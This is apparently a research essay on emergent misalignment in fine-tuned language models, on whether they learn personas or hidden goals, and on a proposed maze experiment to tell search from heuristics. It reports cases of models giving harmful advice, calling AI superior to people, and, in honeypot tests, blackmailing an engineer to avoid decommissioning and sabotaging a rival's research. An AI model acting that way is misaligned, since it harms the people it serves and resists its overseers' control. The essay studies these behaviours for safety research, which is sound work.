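A short period of extra training can change a language model's behaviour on almost any subject, including subjects the training examples never mention. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions.

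Betley and colleagues discovered the effect after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. For *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues built datasets that produce it more reliably. They had GPT-4o write questions on a subject such as medicine and a subtly wrong answer to each, and fine-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers. They asked each model eight open-ended questions hundreds of times and had another language model rate the responses. Every model became broadly misaligned while remaining coherent. Some responses recommended unnecessary surgery as a way for doctors to earn more, and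 others called AI superior to people.

The 2026 conference version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a survey in which experts failed to predict this result. The survey was pre-registered, meaning its organisers fixed the method before collecting answers. The training examples fit at least two rules: give bad answers about medicine, or give bad answers about everything. Because all the examples are about medicine, which rule the model learns depends on its inductive biases, as it did for the maze agent whose doors were all red.

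### A model that misbehaves only in medicine

To study this choice, Soligo's group needed a model that had learned the narrow rule, which was hard to produce. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned responses to about 40% of general ones. The group also tried adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were harmful. With one harmful example for every twelve good ones, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

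A direct penalty on changed behaviour worked better. The researchers trained the model to minimise

J = L_med + λ · D_other

where L_med is the loss on the bad medical advice, meaning how poorly the model predicts those answers. D_other is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on other subjects, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned responses to the general questions. So the network is able to represent the narrow rule, and something other than a lack of capacity must explain why it normally learns the general one.

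A model trained with a lighter penalty looked narrow at first, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied its fine-tuned parameters by a larger factor. The lighter penalty had only hidden the general change. The researchers compared only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

### Efficiency, stability and influence on pretraining text

The researchers compared three forms of fine-tuning, all in one middle layer of the network. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers that the network adds to its activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, which keep a weight matrix W₀ fixed and train two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, giving W = W₀ + AB. For each form, the researchers trained a general and a narrow version and compared them on several measures.

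Efficiency is how low the loss on the training answers gets at a given parameter norm, the overall size of the change made by fine-tuning. After training, the researchers scaled each change by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each size. The narrow version typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss. With both versions at their best sizes, the general one still predicted the bad medical advice better, even though it had also learned to misbehave on subjects where doing so did not lower the training loss.

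Stability is how little the loss rises when the change is disturbed. The researchers replaced each trained vector or table x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as large as x, the formula turns x without making it longer or shorter. A value of ε = 0.1 turns it by about 6°, and ε = 0.5 turns it by 30°. At every noise level, and in all three forms of fine-tuning, the loss rose more for the narrow version.

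Soligo and colleagues also compared how much changes of the same norm alter the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general version altered them more, which suggests it uses a distinction that already mattered for predicting ordinary text.

To test whether the extra penalty explained why the narrow models predicted the medical answers less well, the researchers removed it from models that had already learned the narrow rule and continued training on the medical examples. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the general solution, rather than improving at giving bad medical advice while behaving well elsewhere. This is also evidence for low path dependence in this setting, since training reached the general rule even when it started from the narrow one.

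Efficiency and stability are reasonable measures of simplicity. Efficiency resembles the measure that Ge and colleagues used, and a stable solution has a shorter description length because each number can be less precise. If the general steering vector needed one less bit of precision in each of its 5,120 numbers, its description would be 5,120 bits shorter. The vector would also occupy a larger share of the possible parameter settings, which is the quantity Hubinger wanted counting arguments to use.

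These measures apply to the change, not to the whole model. General misalignment may be simple only for a network already trained on a lot of text about villains, which would fit what Marty and colleagues suggested about pretrained networks. Soligo and colleagues also note that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise rather than only explain a result they already had, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to check their ideas about where the general solution comes from.

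### A persona, a goal or an unreliable gate

We cannot tell what the model has learned from the solution's low norm and stability. It may have learned to adopt a different persona. Pretraining text contains many characters, and people who deliberately give dangerous medical advice tend to be bad in other ways too. A model that can already imitate such characters may need only a small change to answer as one of them. OpenAI explains emergent misalignment as the strengthening of a misaligned persona, and found that further training on correct information can move the model back towards helpful behaviour.

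A second possibility, the mesa-optimiser explanation, is that the model has acquired a new goal, such as harming people, and looks for ways to achieve it in whatever situation it is in.

The third is that a narrow model needs an internal test of whether a question is medical before it gives a bad answer, and even occasional errors in that test can greatly increase its loss. Suppose a general model assigns a probability of 90% to every bad answer in the training set, for a loss of 0.15 bits per answer. A narrow model assigns 95% to the bad answer on 95 of every 100 questions, but mistakes the other five for non-medical questions and assigns the bad answer only 1%. Each mistake adds a loss of 6.6 bits, so the narrow model's average loss is about 0.40 bits per answer, even though it does better on almost every question.

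Uncertainty about whether a question is medical could increase the narrow solution's loss even if the gate rarely fails outright. A capable model probably seldom fails to recognise a medical question, and it could always treat doubtful cases as medical. But a model that assigns only a 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical has to lower its confidence in the bad answer accordingly, while a model with no gate does not. If this explains the narrow solution's extra loss, that loss should be concentrated on borderline medical questions. Researchers could check this by comparing the two versions question by question.

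The gate explanation does not explain why a network has a single direction for being harmful in general, so it complements the persona explanation. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that emergent misalignment disappeared when they trained a model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) and bad behaviour. The extra complexity of a gate would not explain this on its own, so such associations matter too. Soligo and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to tell the model during training that it makes mistakes. This fits both explanations, because the instruction accounts for the wrong answers without a bad character and also serves as a perfectly reliable gate.

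The model might misbehave broadly because fine-tuning changed its persona, or because a gate confining the misbehaviour to the training domain would add complexity. Both are versions of the simplicity-bias explanation, since in each the model adopts the simplest change that fits the examples. That change could also involve search. If a pretrained model already plans on behalf of the characters it imitates, fine-tuning might only have to replace the objective, and that change could be small and stable. The efficiency results therefore support a bias towards simple changes but are not evidence against a mesa-optimiser.

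### How well one persona fits the behaviour

The evidence for a persona comes mainly from causal interventions. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a normal model's activations made it misbehave, and removing the vector's direction from a misaligned model's activations largely restored normal behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific features in four models. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those related to the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of responses, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

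Broad generalisation can also be beneficial. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that had been trained only to be helpful, teaching it to respond well in two areas, harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in other areas, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Models trained on consequentialist answers also agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones, as one would expect if they had taken on a recognisable ethical character.

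Other results fit a single persona less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models acted harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others acted harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A deceptive persona might also act harmfully while claiming to be aligned, so the finding is hard to interpret without other signs of deception.

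*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. For 822 prompts, the researchers measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's responses tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Grouping the prompts into bins of up to 20 and choosing the best layer probably inflated the correlation, but the same pattern appeared across many layers.

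Misalignment therefore fades with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this rules out a general evil persona, because models that were only instructed to be evil showed an average correlation of just −0.08. But the results varied widely between models. The instruction produced a correlation of −0.66 in Olmo, close to the −0.65 after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. The comparison is evidence against a complete switch of character, but a persona could still be more active in some contexts than in others.

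Li and colleagues also tested whether all misaligned models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosine similarities above 0.8 between the vectors from different models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on bad financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical model and one trained on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned responses from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Networks can apparently become broadly misaligned in more than one way.

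Emergent misalignment depends on the format of the training data as well as its content. Li's group converted datasets between ordinary advice and computer code while keeping the material the same, and the code versions produced much less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but model-generated questions and answers based on the same content did. If generalisation depended only on the content being harmful, the format should make little difference.

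### What the explanations predict in multi-step tasks

Answers to single questions cannot show whether a model has a persona or a goal, since a villain and a planner with a harmful objective might give the same answer. Tasks with many steps are more informative. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might manage a clinic's appointments and cancel several urgent bookings. If a receptionist then restores the bookings, the persona and goal explanations predict different behaviour from the model.

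| Explanation | The receptionist blocks the cancellations | The model learns that cancelled patients get faster treatment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Change of persona | It does something else that fits the character, perhaps unrelated to the bookings | It may keep cancelling, because cancelling looks callous |
| New goal of harming patients | It finds another way to delay their treatment | It stops cancelling, because this no longer serves the goal |
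| No gate on bad answers | It makes further bad decisions that do not build on each other | It keeps making bad decisions |

These contrasts are clearest when the persona has no plans of its own. A model imitating a villain who wants to harm patients could also find new ways to harm them, and it would then be searching for actions that serve the villain's objective. The remaining question would be whether this objective persists when the model no longer has a reason to play the character.

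Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive, which would be surprising in a capable planner. However, their questions gave the models little opportunity to plan. MacDiarmid and colleagues did test models on tasks that require a series of actions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports their finding that standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely on chat-like prompts but left it misaligned on agentic tasks. The model may have had a harmful goal and concealed it in conversation. A simpler explanation is that training on conversations may have changed behaviour mainly in conversations.

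Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) support the simpler possibility in *Teaching Claude Why* with evidence from Claude, Anthropic's language model. They studied honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, Claude has the goal of serving American interests and discovers from an engineer's emails that he is having an affair. The engineer is about to decommission Claude. Some models wrote that decommissioning would prevent them from pursuing the goal, and then blackmailed him over the affair. The plan was new, but its objective came from the scenario's instructions, so the blackmail does not show that training had given the model a goal of its own.

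In a similar scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research much more often when the AI was not called Claude. A goal that the network pursues in every context should not depend on the AI's name, but a persona may well. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and that in a situation this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

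A model can compare options without being misaligned. After further training, a model in the blackmail scenario wrote out five options, including blackmail and exposing the engineer to his superiors, and chose to comply with the shutdown. If that text reflects how the model reached its decision, the model searched both before and after the training, and the training changed how it judged the options.

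### Alignment training that stays narrow

Training Claude to resist one kind of temptation did not make it behave well everywhere, although it should have if the general solution were always simpler. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model faced a honeypot much like those in the test and declined to act unethically. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data. But training on these near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

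Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced as much improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on them also did best in the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial, as the misalignment rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the final step of rewriting them to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

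Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also improved behaviour in tests that didn't resemble them. It cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with documents of this kind. Training on stories of misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to vanish after further training in reasoning. Neither these stories nor documents about aligned AIs had much effect on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The models and documents differed from Anthropic's, so the conflict may be due to details that neither company has isolated.

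Training often seems to have only narrow effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Emergent misalignment therefore does not reflect a general rule that models adopt the broadest pattern in their training data.

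*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses an economic model to show why we should not expect such a rule. The agent in the model changes its biases in response to training in some situations, then acts on the new biases in others. If the biases can take any form, the value of this carry-over vanishes, because the agent can adjust its behaviour separately in every situation and has no reason to change it where it was not trained. Broad generalisation requires some restriction on the available changes, or a penalty for making separate adjustments.

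For bad medical advice, the efficiency and stability results suggest that the separate adjustment is more complex than a broad change. For the honeypots, the separate adjustment may be simple. A model that already behaves well in most of them can learn to recognise a familiar trap and decline, and this shortcut predicts the transcripts nearly as well as a broad change of character would. If the transcripts also include ethical reasons, the shortcut becomes less accurate, because it predicts the decision but not the explanation. The compression account of Marty and colleagues therefore implies that the model should give up the shortcut sooner.

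Researchers could test this with Soligo's measures. They could train narrow and broad versions of a model on the near-copies and on the ethical advice, then compare their loss at equal norms and under equal noise. If simplicity explains the uneven results, the narrow version should have lower loss on the near-copies and the broad version should have lower loss on the advice. If the broad version had lower loss on both, the measures would have failed to predict what Kutasov and colleagues observed.

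## What the cases show together, and a design that would separate the explanations

Researchers have studied three aspects of how trained models generalise: their behaviour on new inputs, the mechanism inside the network that produces that behaviour, and selection, or why training arrived at this model rather than another that fits the data equally well. The mesa-optimiser explanation is mainly about mechanism, and the simplicity-bias explanation is mainly about selection. In the table, "partly" under mechanism means that researchers found relevant information in the activations but did not trace the whole computation.

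| Case | What the researchers varied | Behaviour | Mechanism | Selection | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks (Mingard and colleagues) | Starting parameters, complexity of the target | Yes | No | Yes | Whether networks favour functions with repetitive outputs |
| Coloured digits (Marty and colleagues) | Amount of data, reliability of the cues | Yes | No | Yes | When a complex cue replaces a simple one |
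| Regression (von Oswald and colleagues) | Depth of the network | Yes | Yes, for one layer | No | Whether a transformer can fit a model within a prompt |
| Regression (Hill and colleagues) | Directions of the inputs | Yes | Partly | No | Whether transformers run least squares |
| Urns and regression (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Number of tasks, length of training | Yes | No | Yes | When memorising replaces generalising |
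| Markov chains (Gibson and colleagues) | Number of chains, speed of learning each circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which circuit forms first |
| Maze agents (Brown and Young) | Training goals and their order | Yes | No | Partly | Which goal an agent appears to learn |
| Maze agent (Mini and colleagues) | Activations that track the cheese | Yes | Partly | No | Whether the agent uses a goal's location |
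| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Planned routes, thinking time, stage of training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Whether an agent plans |
| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Path channels and the weights between them | Yes | Yes | No | How an agent builds and selects plans |
| Chess (Sandmann and colleagues) | Weight given to the opponent's threats | Yes | Partly | No | Whether look-ahead decides the move |
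| Bad medical advice (Soligo and colleagues) | Penalty on changes outside medicine | Yes | Partly | Yes | Whether broad misbehaviour is the simpler change |

Most studies of how training selects a solution measure only behaviour, while most studies of mechanism examine a finished network and do not vary how it was trained. So good evidence for simplicity bias and good evidence for learned search can coexist without having much bearing on each other.

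Gibson and colleagues measured all three aspects, but their transformers predicted the next state of a Markov chain and had no goal. Of the studies on agents, the one by Bush and colleagues came closest. They tested behaviour, altered the agent's plans, and tracked the plans through 50 versions of the network saved during training. However, they changed the agent's planned route but not its purpose, and they did not compare the complexity of planning with that of a heuristic policy. No study appears to measure all three aspects in one model that might have a mesa-objective.

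### A task on which the candidates disagree

An experiment that did so would need a task on which the candidate explanations agree during training and disagree afterwards. Imagine a maze game in which a lamp and a bell always stand together in an alcove, and the agent earns a reward for entering it. In most training levels, arrows on the floor mark the shortest route. At least three policies would then do well:

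- **A heuristic policy** follows the arrows and, where there are none, heads straight for the lamp.
- **A search for the lamp** compares possible routes and takes one that reaches the lamp.
- **A search for the bell** does the same for the bell.

In the new levels, the lamp and bell stand far apart, and both the arrows and the straight line to the lamp lead into dead ends. The heuristic policy should get stuck, while the two search policies should each take a detour to a different object. Before training any networks, the researchers would write a program for each policy and run all three on the new levels. They would keep only the levels on which the programs end up in different places. The programs would also give a predicted success rate for each policy, since even a poor heuristic sometimes reaches an object by luck.

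The researchers would then rank the three candidates by a measure of complexity chosen in advance. They could adapt the method of Marty and colleagues by estimating each program's description length from how quickly new networks learn to predict its moves. Suppose the heuristic takes 400 bits, the search for the lamp 700 and the search for the bell 900. If each level without arrows adds 1.5 more bits to the heuristic's total than to that of the search for the lamp, the 300-bit gap between them closes after 200 such levels. That is 4,000 training levels if 5% of them lack arrows, or 1,000 if 20% do.

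This ranking also predicts which mesa-objective should emerge. The lamp and the bell are equally good goals in training, so a simplicity bias should favour the lamp, which ranks as simpler. A program whose moves are easy to learn is not necessarily short, so the researchers could also find the smallest network that plays like each program. They could state beforehand which measure they will use if the two disagree.

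### Changing the conditions of training

Ranking the candidates predicts what training will favour. To find out why it does so, the researchers would vary three conditions:

- **Diversity of the environment:** The share of levels without arrows could be 1% or 20%. Simply adding more levels with arrows would not do, because one rule would still cover nearly all of them.
- **A penalty on description length:** Training could minimise J = L_task + λ · L(w), where L_task measures poor play, L(w) is the number of bits needed to store the weights, and λ is either zero or large. One way to estimate L(w) is to add noise to the weights during training and charge for the precision that each one needs.
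- **Computation per decision:** A recurrent network like the Sokoban agent could run its layers once or nine times before each move. Because it reuses the same weights, it gets more time without a longer description.

Two settings for each of the three conditions give eight combinations. Training ten networks per combination would take 80 in total, which is realistic for a small maze game, since Brown and Young trained 298 agents.

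Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument implies that the penalty will make search more common. If Vendrov is right that limits on computation matter more, the penalty should have little effect on networks that run their layers only once. The most interesting outcome would be an interaction, in which the penalty makes search more common only in networks with enough computing time to carry it out. If the penalty instead produces more arrow-followers regardless of computing time, simplicity favours the arrow-following heuristic on this task.

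A penalty can also simply make a network perform worse, so researchers should compare networks across conditions only when their training rewards are similar. They should also check that the penalty shortened the descriptions.

### Swapping the objective

If a network has a mesa-objective, changing it should produce new plans that suit the new objective. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes this operation as a way to make AI systems safe: find the search process inside a system and point it at a better target. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* divides the problem into finding the parts of an agent that determine what its search is directed towards, and changing their contents. The same operation can test whether there is any search to redirect. In the maze game, it would work as follows:

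1. Find the pattern of activations that marks the lamp's square as the destination. Copying activations between levels can show which ones affect the route.
2. Remove this pattern from the lamp's square and add it to the bell's square, leaving the rest of the network alone.
3. Use probes to check that the network still registers the lamp and the bell in their true positions.
4. Run the network on levels where the direct way to the bell is a dead end, and record which object it reaches first.

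Checking the network's perception is necessary because an intervention may change that instead of the network's goal. Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from it.

The dead ends matter because a heuristic policy can also be redirected. Changing one of the maze agent's 32,768 activations often sent it to a location the researchers chose, but a policy that walks towards whatever location the network marks would respond the same way. The researchers' statistics suggest that the agent worked at least partly this way. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice, even after the researchers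 controlled for walking distance. A planner comparing routes should use only walking distance.

Two recent studies of robot-control models suggest how to score a swap. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) identifies the goal a robot pursued as the first one whose condition holds for five steps or until the episode ends. If the robot reaches no goal, the attempt counts as a stall. This rule prevents researchers from deciding afterwards what an agent was trying to do. *Editing the Goal* (2026) tests its edits in four scenes where changing the written instruction redirected the robot in all five attempts. A similar check in the maze game would exclude levels where the agent could not reach the bell even if that were its goal. But both robots receive their goals as instructions, so a successful edit would not show that training had given them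 goals of their own.

The Sokoban agent would be a good first test of the swap. Some of its kernels start paths at the targets, and others extend them. Researchers could make the kernels that start paths respond to another kind of tile and leave the ones that extend paths unchanged. If the agent then pushed boxes around obstacles to the new tiles, its objective would be at least partly separable from its search, which would strengthen the case for calling it a mesa-optimiser.

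### Controls

A swap might fail because the network has no objective or because the researchers cannot find it. To distinguish these, they need a network that they know searches. They could build a planner with a known objective into a network by hand, then give the network to a second team to analyse. If the second team can't redirect it, their failure to redirect a trained network is little evidence that the trained network has no objective.

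They also need a network that behaves like a planner but does not search, so they would train another network to imitate the built-in planner's moves. The imitator may still learn to search, because Leela's chess network learned to look ahead while predicting the results of a tree search. It should therefore have only a few layers and a single pass per move, and analysts should look for search in it too. If the imitator passes the swap test, either heuristics can pass the test or the imitator has learned to search.

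Each swap also needs a control that copies activations without changing the goal. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 channels that tracked the cheese with those from another maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of 200 cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so some of the effect came from other differences between the mazes. Random changes of the same size, which Bush and colleagues used as a baseline, would show how often general disruption produces the desired route by chance.

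### What each result would count for

| Result | What it counts for |
|---|---|
| After the swap, the network finds detours to the bell about as often as the built-in planner, and search was not the simplest candidate | The mesa-optimiser explanation, and against simplicity bias by the chosen measure |
| The network follows the arrows into dead ends, the heuristic was the simplest candidate, and the swap produces no detours | The simplicity-bias explanation |
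| The network searches, search was the simplest candidate, and the penalty on description length makes search more common | Both: simplicity helps explain why training produced search, and search explains the behaviour |
| Networks with the same training data and settings learn different policies, or the order of the levels changes the outcome | Path dependence |
| The network uses a heuristic that ranked as more complex than another policy that fits equally well | Neither explanation, at least by the chosen measure |
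| The swap sends the network straight towards the bell, but it gets stuck in dead ends | A heuristic policy with a movable target |
| The swap fails in the built-in planner too | None, because the method cannot detect a known objective |

A result can support path dependence as well as one of the explanations. For example, if six of ten identically trained networks search and four follow arrows, we need the mesa-optimiser explanation for the six and a heuristic for the other four. An account of selection then has to explain the split. Different random seeds alone could cause it. To show that the order of the levels matters, the researchers would have to change the order while keeping the levels the same.

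### Scoring the levels

The programs written at the start make it possible to weigh the results numerically. Suppose search predicts that a network will reroute to the bell in 90% of levels after the swap, while the heuristic predicts 30%. A rerouted level is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely under search. A level without rerouting is 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely under the heuristic. If one network reroutes in k of 20 levels, the odds in favour of search are

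3^k / 7^(20−k)

provided we considered both explanations equally likely beforehand and the levels are independent once we know which explanation is right. With 15 rerouted levels, this is 14,348,907/16,807, or about 850 to 1 in favour of search. With 12, it is 531,441/5,764,801, or about 11 to 1 in favour of the heuristic.

A difference of three levels reverses the conclusion because each additional rerouted level multiplies the odds by 21. The 90% and 30% rates therefore have to be good estimates. For example, if the built-in planner reroutes in only 75% of levels, 90% is too high a prediction for a trained searcher.

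These odds also compare only two explanations, and both can be wrong. If search is right, a network will reroute in 12 or fewer of 20 levels about once in 2,400 tests, and if the heuristic is right, it will reroute in 12 or more about once in 200. A result of 12 therefore fits the heuristic better, but fits neither explanation well. Perhaps the network searches only when the bell is nearby, or the swap changed only part of its objective.

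Suppose the researchers had named a third candidate in advance, a mixture of search and heuristics that reroutes in 60% of levels. With 12 rerouted levels, the result would favour this mixture over the heuristic by about 47 to 1 and over search by about 500 to 1. If they chose the 60% after seeing the result, the comparison would be unfair, because some rate will always fit the data. They would need new levels to test the mixture.

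### Why networks are the units that count

Odds of 850 to 1 apply to one network, which is one sample of what training can produce. Judging whether training tends to produce search requires looking at many networks. Gibson and colleagues found that the random seed could determine which circuit a transformer formed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that it could determine which colour channel an agent used. Testing one transformer or agent on thousands of extra inputs would not have revealed that another seed could produce a different result.

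A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little extra levels can add. If results from the same network have a correlation of ρ, then m levels from that network provide as much information about the training procedure as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

levels from separate networks. With ρ = 0.5, 20 levels from one network are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and 100 levels are worth only about 2. Doubling the number of networks, by contrast, doubles the information.

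Test levels can also be less independent than their number suggests. Bush and colleagues tested their interventions on 200 levels of each type, which they made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. They repeated the tests with five separately trained sets of probes to check that the result did not depend on a particular probe. But they ran all the tests on the same agent, so the results are good evidence that this agent plans and weaker evidence about how often training produces agents that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison with four more networks is better evidence on the latter.

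The researchers would therefore use the levels to classify each network, then count networks. Suppose they find search in eight of the ten networks trained with 20% arrowless levels and in two of the ten trained with 1%. If the share of arrowless levels made no difference, at least eight of the ten searchers would fall in the 20% group only about 1.2% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence that diversity encourages search, even though the sample size is 20 networks, not the hundreds of levels used to classify them.

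### Can a goal be fitted to any behaviour?

Any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so the mesa-optimiser explanation predicts nothing if researchers can choose the goal after watching the agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, address this by measuring how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision with k options, their measure is

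MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

where a is the agent's action, s is its situation, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. The policy π_β pursues the proposed goal with a level of competence β. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β·u), where u is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because π_β is as random as it can be for a given level of success.

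In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards some cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which also predicts 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

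The measure avoids trivial goals by defining goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, and not over actions. If goals could include actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation could get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for a known goal fell as they enlarged the region that counted as success, because more policies could then succeed by accident. The bell in the maze game should therefore be hard to reach by chance.

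MEG can't distinguish search from a heuristic, because a mouse that plans its route gets the same score as one that doesn't if they make the same moves. MEG compares a goal's predictions with random choice, whereas the proposed experiment compares them with a specific heuristic's predictions on levels where the two differ. The score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe the agent, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. They suggest that examining a network's internal algorithm could avoid this problem.

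Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and many models may fit. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard see the same difficulty in methods based on networks' internal activations. For example, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) trains classifiers on activations from models trained with sparse or dense objectives and treats sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. That paper describes its work as "quite preliminary".

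The objection is right about the exact content of goals. If a network goes to the bell after the swap, we can't tell from this alone whether its new objective is bells, brass objects or that particular square. But the design only requires us to choose between candidates named in advance, which make different predictions about levels that nobody used to fit them. Adding levels with brass objects other than bells could narrow the objective down. Whether a network compares routes is a question about its mechanism, and the answer doesn't depend on how precisely we describe the destination.

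A model that searches but misjudges the maze through limited ability may also look like one following a bad heuristic. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, cross grids presented as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have acted sensibly on an inaccurate map.

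Judging moves against reconstructed maps can also count too many of them as optimal. When Arghal and colleagues allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more of the model's moves counted as optimal. Some of this increase is automatic, because with more possible maps, almost any move is optimal on at least one. The maze researchers should fix the number of candidate maps beforehand and check how many of the same moves count as optimal on maps from unrelated levels.

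In another of their tests, the model made errors that an inaccurate map would not obviously explain. The grid contained a key that opened nothing, and the model collected it in 17% of attempts. Of the model's suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Useless objects like this would be a good addition to the maze levels, because a heuristic policy is more likely than an accurate planner to move towards them.

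### Search spread through the network

The swap test assumes that researchers can find an objective, but a network may store it in many places at once. Mini and colleagues could steer their agent slightly better by changing all 11 channels than by changing one, but moving the cheese still worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS-20B with those from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choice of actions changed only when they did this in all layers at once, although probes could read the positions from a single layer. The robot-control model studied in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* also spreads the goal over many tokens.

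A failed swap in one layer is therefore weak evidence against search. But replacing all of a network's activations with those from another level amounts to showing it that level, and a heuristic policy would respond to that too. The intervention has to be large enough to change the objective without disturbing the rest of the level's representation.

The researchers could start with one layer and add more until the swap works in a set of practice levels, then test the same intervention on new levels. *Editing the Goal* makes a similar comparison, changing the goal word either at one layer or at that layer and every later one. Throughout, the probes should still find the lamp, the bell and the walls in their true positions. If the swap works only when it also changes the positions the probes find, it has replaced the model's representation of the level as well as its objective.

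The analysts can use the network with the built-in planner to test how sensitive their method is. Its designers could mix the channels that hold the objective with many others, and undo the mixing just before the planner uses them. The network would compute the same moves, but no single channel would contain its objective. If the analysts can redirect this version too, their failure to redirect a trained network becomes much stronger evidence that the trained network has no separate objective. Even then, the trained network might search in a way that builds the objective into each step, as the Sokoban agent partly does.

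### Models that recognise the test

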